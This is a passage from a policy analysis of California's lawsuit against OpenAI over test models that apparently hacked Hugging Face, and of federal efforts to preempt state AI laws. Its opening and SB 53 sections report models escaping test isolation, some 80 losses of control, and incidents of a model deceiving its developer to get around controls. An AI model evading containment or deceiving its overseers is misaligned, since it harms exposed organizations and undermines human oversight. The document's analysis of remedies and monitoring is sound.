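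Any penalty the Foundation pays would come out of charitable assets, which the attorney general is supposed to protect. Bonta could limit this by seeking most of the money from the Group, though the Foundation would still lose a little through its shares in the Group.

Court orders could matter more than the penalties. A judge could order OpenAI to keep dangerous tests isolated from the internet, monitor them continuously, report escapes to the state and pay for regular outside inspections. OpenAI says it is already doing part of this. In August it promised more isolated sandboxes, restricted internet access and more computing power for monitoring, according to *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026). The simplest order would make those promises binding.

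A detailed technical order would be harder to write. It would have to be clear enough for OpenAI to know when it is violating it, and a rule that suits the models of 2026 could be useless or harmful a year later. Judges aren't well placed to revise security standards every few months. An independent monitor could do that work and report to the court, as an auditor will under the Meta settlement.

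The court could in theory go further and stop OpenAI from testing certain models until it meets a standard. OpenAI would object that this amounts to a state license for AI research. In a different lawsuit over AI's dangers, it has argued that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to the plaintiff's Scientific American article, *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*. The argument seems weaker against Bonta, who is using two laws that California's legislature passed and told him to enforce, but it might still persuade a judge to issue a narrower order.

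Finally, an abatement order like the one in the lead paint case might require OpenAI to pay for defenses at the organizations most exposed to its agents, which is close to what Delangue asked for in July. The state would need to show which defenses are necessary because of the risk from OpenAI's testing, since any organization online already has to protect itself from human hackers.

### Why SB 53 is not among the claims

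California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, places most of its duties on AI developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with over 10^26 computing operations. OpenAI almost certainly qualifies. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally, and follow it. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage those risks, though the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

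This sounds much like Bonta's case, but SB 53 is not a separate claim in the suit. The complaint's title page doesn't cite the act, and neither the summary of the suit in the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) nor the main news reports mention it. Bonta could still rely on the act indirectly, through the "unlawful" part of the UCL.

He hasn't explained the choice. One likely reason is the act's high threshold for harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The attack on Hugging Face fell far short of those thresholds, so the state would have to argue about what the same models might have done elsewhere.

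The duty to report incidents has a similar limit. Developers must normally tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, but nobody has reported either here. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI and the state could argue for a long time about whether a cybersecurity evaluation is such a test.

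The UCL avoids these disputes. It requires no minimum level of harm and has no special defense for statements made in good faith, and courts have applied it for decades. Because it is a general consumer law, it is also a less obvious target for people who want to block state AI laws.

Suing under the UCL instead of SB 53 lowers the maximum penalty. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, so if each of the 80 losses of control had also been a separate violation of the act, the maximum would be $80 million, compared with $400,000 under the UCL. The SB 53 figure could be lower, since many of the incidents may not have violated the act. Bonta can ask to add SB 53 claims to the lawsuit later, and the records he is demanding would show whether he has grounds to.

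### The case in early December

No response from OpenAI or court ruling appears to be public as of early December. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a lawsuit, so the first filing may not come until the middle of the month or later. OpenAI will probably first ask the judge to dismiss some or all of the claims. At that stage, the judge must assume the state's factual allegations are true and would decide only whether unsafe testing can be a public nuisance and whether statements about a laboratory can break a consumer law.

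## Federal attempts to limit state AI enforcement

In the February interview, Bonta warned against giving Congress exclusive authority over AI, citing its gridlock on data protection and AI. His cases against AI companies rest on California law, so a federal law that displaced it (preemption) could end them.

He is right about data protection. Congress has debated a general privacy law for years without passing one, while California passed its own in 2018. Its record on AI is more mixed. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which covers non-consensual intimate images, including AI-made ones, so Congress can act on the kind of image at issue in the Grok case when both parties agree.

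Attorney General Bonta objects to exclusive federal authority over AI, but not to all federal rules. In a November 2025 statement, he welcomed efforts by Congress to address AI's risks but said states must keep the right to protect their residents in the meantime. This position is compatible with a federal minimum standard that states can exceed.

### The case for a single national rule

In his 2025 executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, President Trump argued that 50 different sets of state rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and that some states regulate beyond their borders.

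Developers usually offer the same model across the country. A company that must report a serious incident to California within 15 days could face a different deadline, form and definition of "serious" in every other state. Large states also have outsized influence. For example, a California court order against OpenAI would affect its users in Texas, who cannot vote in California.

The cost argument is strongest for laws on how companies build and document AI, though its strength varies by law. Few start-ups, for example, are large enough to face most of SB 53's duties. The argument is weaker for laws against deception, which every state has, because a company that describes its safeguards accurately will mostly comply with all of them.

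The most sweeping proposal of 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws before Congress had written any national rules to replace them.

### Four ways to displace state law

The surest way to limit state AI enforcement is an act of Congress, because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme. The act can list the state laws it overrides. If it doesn't, a court can still find that the act overrides a conflicting state law, for example because a company can't obey both. Section 230 is an existing federal law that overrides some state laws, and xAI could use it against some of California's claims.

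A federal agency can also override state law with a binding regulation, but only within the powers Congress has given it. A policy statement generally can't override state law, though it may influence judges.

The Justice Department can sue a state or join a company's lawsuit against one, but it has to persuade a judge that the state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. It could argue that the law violates the Commerce Clause, which limits how far states can interfere with interstate trade. The US Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

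Finally, Congress can attach conditions to federal grants, leaving each state to choose between the grant and its AI law. Agencies can add conditions only where Congress allows it.

An executive order can direct federal officials to use their existing powers over regulation, lawsuits and grants, but it can't repeal a state law or give an agency new authority. Trump's order, which left every California AI law in force, reflects these limits by directing officials to act "consistent with applicable law" and to draft a proposal for Congress.

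### The ten-year ban and the defense bill

In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a large budget bill. Bonta wrote to congressional leaders several times to oppose the ban. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

The House text exempted criminal laws, as well as requirements under general laws that treated AI like other products with comparable functions, so it would not have blocked all state action against AI companies. It had no exception for child safety. A late Senate compromise would have added one, but only for laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. That compromise collapsed before the vote.

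Supporters tried again that fall through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual military policy bill. On 25 November, 36 attorneys general, including Bonta, urged Congress to reject the proposal. They came from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The opposition was bipartisan and included Republican-led states such as Idaho, Louisiana, Mississippi and Tennessee. Congress left the proposal out of the final act.

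### Trump's order of December 2025

Trump signed the order on 11 December, after Congress had twice declined to act. It set several tasks:

- The attorney general had 30 days to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws.
- States with laws on that list would lose access to some federal broadband money, as far as federal law allows.
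- Other agencies had to consider whether they could require states to suspend such laws in return for grants.
- Two regulators, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), had to consider how federal rules might override state ones.
- White House advisers had to draft a national law for Congress.

The order's exception for child safety laws applies only to the draft law, which must not propose overriding lawful state rules on child safety, data centers or a state's own use of AI. The sections on lawsuits, the Commerce Department's list and funding have no such exception, so the task force could challenge a child safety law without violating the order.

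US Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026. Her memo repeated the order's aim that companies should "be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. The task force's members come from the Solicitor General's office, the Civil Division and the offices of Bondi's two senior deputies, and consult White House adviser David Sacks on which state laws to challenge. Senate Democrats led by Ed Markey had already introduced a bill to block the order.

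The order doesn't seem to have discouraged states much. Six months later, they were "increasingly" regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

### The FCC and the FTC

In September 2025, before the order, the FCC asked whether state AI laws were preventing companies from providing wireline telecommunications services. It cited a 1996 law that overrides state rules that do so.

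On 18 December, Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected that the FCC's notice was too vague to support a regulation and that the agency has no authority over information services like AI, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). The second argument seems strong, because a rule against making fake nudes with Grok doesn't prevent anyone from running a telephone network.

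Trump's order also told the FCC to begin considering a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models once the Commerce Department published its list. This assignment matters more to California because such a standard could conflict directly with SB 53. But the FCC would again have to show that Congress had given it power over AI developers.

The FTC issued its proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026, almost four months after the order's deadline. The FTC argues that a developer that secretly steers a model away from what users reasonably expect may be violating the federal ban on deceptive business practices, even if it does so to comply with a state law. It concludes that federal law overrides such a state law where the two conflict, and gives Colorado's AI act as its example.

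The law firm Steptoe notes that the FTC framed the statement as guidance rather than a rule. The digital rights group EFF (2026) argues that the FTC can't override state AI laws that Congress has left alone, and that judging the accuracy of AI output violates the First Amendment. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the FTC is targeting *undisclosed* objectives. A developer might therefore be able to obey both federal and state law by telling users how it adjusted the model.

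### Lawsuits against state AI laws

xAI has sued over AI laws in at least three states. In December 2025 it challenged California's AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. A federal judge refused to block the law, and by April 2026 the case was before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Of the three lawsuits, this one matters most to Bonta, because federal judges in California must follow the Ninth Circuit's rulings.

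On 9 April xAI sued Colorado over its law against "algorithmic discrimination", a law Trump had criticized in his order. The company argued that the law violated free speech and equal protection, interfered with interstate commerce and was too vague. The Justice Department asked to join the suit on 24 April, the first time the federal government had directly joined a lawsuit against a state AI law, according to PPC Land (2026).

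The Justice Department's own complaint relied on equal protection. The department objected that Colorado required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race or sex while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The department can make that claim without a general federal AI law, which Congress hasn't passed.

Colorado then changed the law. Arnold & Porter call it "since-revised", while *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes it as already repealed. Either way, a ruling on the original version would now have much less practical effect. The case was still open on 1 June (Gibson, 2026, *xAI v. Weiser*).

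The Minnesota case is closer to Bonta's xAI investigation because it concerns AI-made nude images. On 18 August the Justice Department filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge to the state's law. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department took no position on whether the judge should block the law, but argued that it goes further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

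A state law that goes further than federal law doesn't necessarily conflict with it, since states often set stricter rules. xAI's complaint doesn't claim preemption and relies only on the First Amendment, according to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* on AI Challenge Watch, a site that tracks such cases. That challenge won xAI the October order that put the law on hold.

Free speech challenges may currently be a greater threat to state AI laws than preemption. They would also be harder for states to overcome, because Congress can repeal a federal law that overrides state rules but can't authorize a state to violate the First Amendment.

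### Proposals in Congress in 2026

The White House released a National AI Legislative Framework in March 2026, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a detailed draft bill called the Great American AI Act.

A draft House bill offered federal AI regulation in exchange for limits on the states. Large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. The 269-page draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. For three years, states could not create or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

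House Democrats rejected the draft bill within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and labor unions and consumer advocates also objected. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Tech Times headline seems too broad, because most consumer protection laws don't target the development of AI models.

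In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. The bill would also override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). This is a more serious answer to Bonta's complaint about gridlock than the 2025 ban, because it would replace state rules with federal ones.

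Neither draft appears to have become law by early December. Any bill the current Congress hasn't passed will expire when the new one meets in January 2027. Democrats won control of Congress in November, so supporters would have to start again with a less friendly majority. Trahan's involvement shows, however, that some Democrats will accept limits on the states in return for strong federal rules.

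The Justice Department announced a separate task force in November to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). Federal cases don't normally prevent a state from enforcing its own laws against the same conduct.

### What would happen to California's cases

Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI uses the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and public nuisance law, neither of which mentions AI. Most federal attempts to limit state enforcement have targeted laws written specifically for AI, so these two claims are fairly safe from them. Zweifel-Keegan noted that the eight states that sued OpenAI in October also relied on general laws.

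Federal law can still override general state laws, however. In 1992 the US Supreme Court held that states could not use their consumer protection laws against misleading airline fare advertising. Congress had overridden state laws "relating to" airline prices, and the court read those words broadly enough to include general laws. A federal ban on state laws "relating to" AI could likewise override general laws and end the OpenAI case, while a ban on laws "targeting" AI development probably wouldn't.

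Although the UCL doesn't target the development of AI models, Bonta's lawsuit does, because it concerns how OpenAI tests them before release. Under the June draft, OpenAI could argue that a court order setting standards for its sandboxes would be the kind of state rule Congress wanted to stop. Bonta could reply that the draft restricts *laws*, and that the UCL applies to OpenAI as it does to a grocery chain. His reading fits the words Law360 quotes better. His deception claim is safer than his nuisance claim, since it would only require OpenAI to tell the truth about its testing.

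The xAI investigation involves both general and specific laws. The UCL and most of the criminal laws on sexual images are general. The Civil Code section on sexually explicit deepfakes also covers images made with ordinary photo-editing software, so Bonta could argue that it isn't an AI law. The section's special rules for deepfake pornography services would be easier to challenge.

If Bonta used the UCL's "unlawful" prong to enforce SB 53 and Congress then overrode SB 53, that part of his claim would fail too.

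The table shows the likely effect of each proposal, as far as its known wording allows.

| Proposal | xAI investigation | OpenAI lawsuit | SB 53 | Chatbot laws for children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year ban, House version (2025) | Mostly survives | Probably survives | Blocked | Mostly blocked |
| Defense bill proposal (2025) | Unclear | Unclear | Probably blocked | Unclear |
| Trump's order (2025) | Survives | Survives | Stays in force, but open to federal lawsuits and funding pressure | Same as SB 53 |
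| FCC inquiry (2025) | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| FTC statement (proposed 2026) | Survives | Survives | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| House draft (June 2026) | Survives | Probably survives, but OpenAI could dispute it | Probably blocked for three years | Probably survives |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | Probably survives | Unclear | Probably blocked | Depends on the exceptions |

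The FTC's theory applies especially poorly to California's cases. It concerns state laws that make a model alter truthful output, and the fake nudes in the xAI investigation are not truthful output. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public, which the federal law itself prohibits.

The Senate draft is harder to judge because it would create a federal duty of care. OpenAI could then argue that a California judge may not use nuisance law to require more caution than the federal duty does. Bonta would want the final text to expressly allow state courts to set a higher standard.

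California's chatbot laws for children, SB 243 and Adam's Law, would benefit most from a child safety exception. But some of SB 243's duties, including its suicide protocol, apply to users of all ages. A narrow exception might protect only the rules for minors.

None of these proposals would stop Bonta from building his AI oversight program. Congress generally can't tell a state which experts to hire, but it could make those experts less useful by overriding the state laws they would help enforce.

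Even a temporary ban could permanently end some claims if it covered the xAI investigation. A three-year ban starting in January 2027 would last until January 2030. Bonta's deadline to sue under the deepfake law over images discovered in January 2026 would pass in January 2029, unless Congress or a court extended it.
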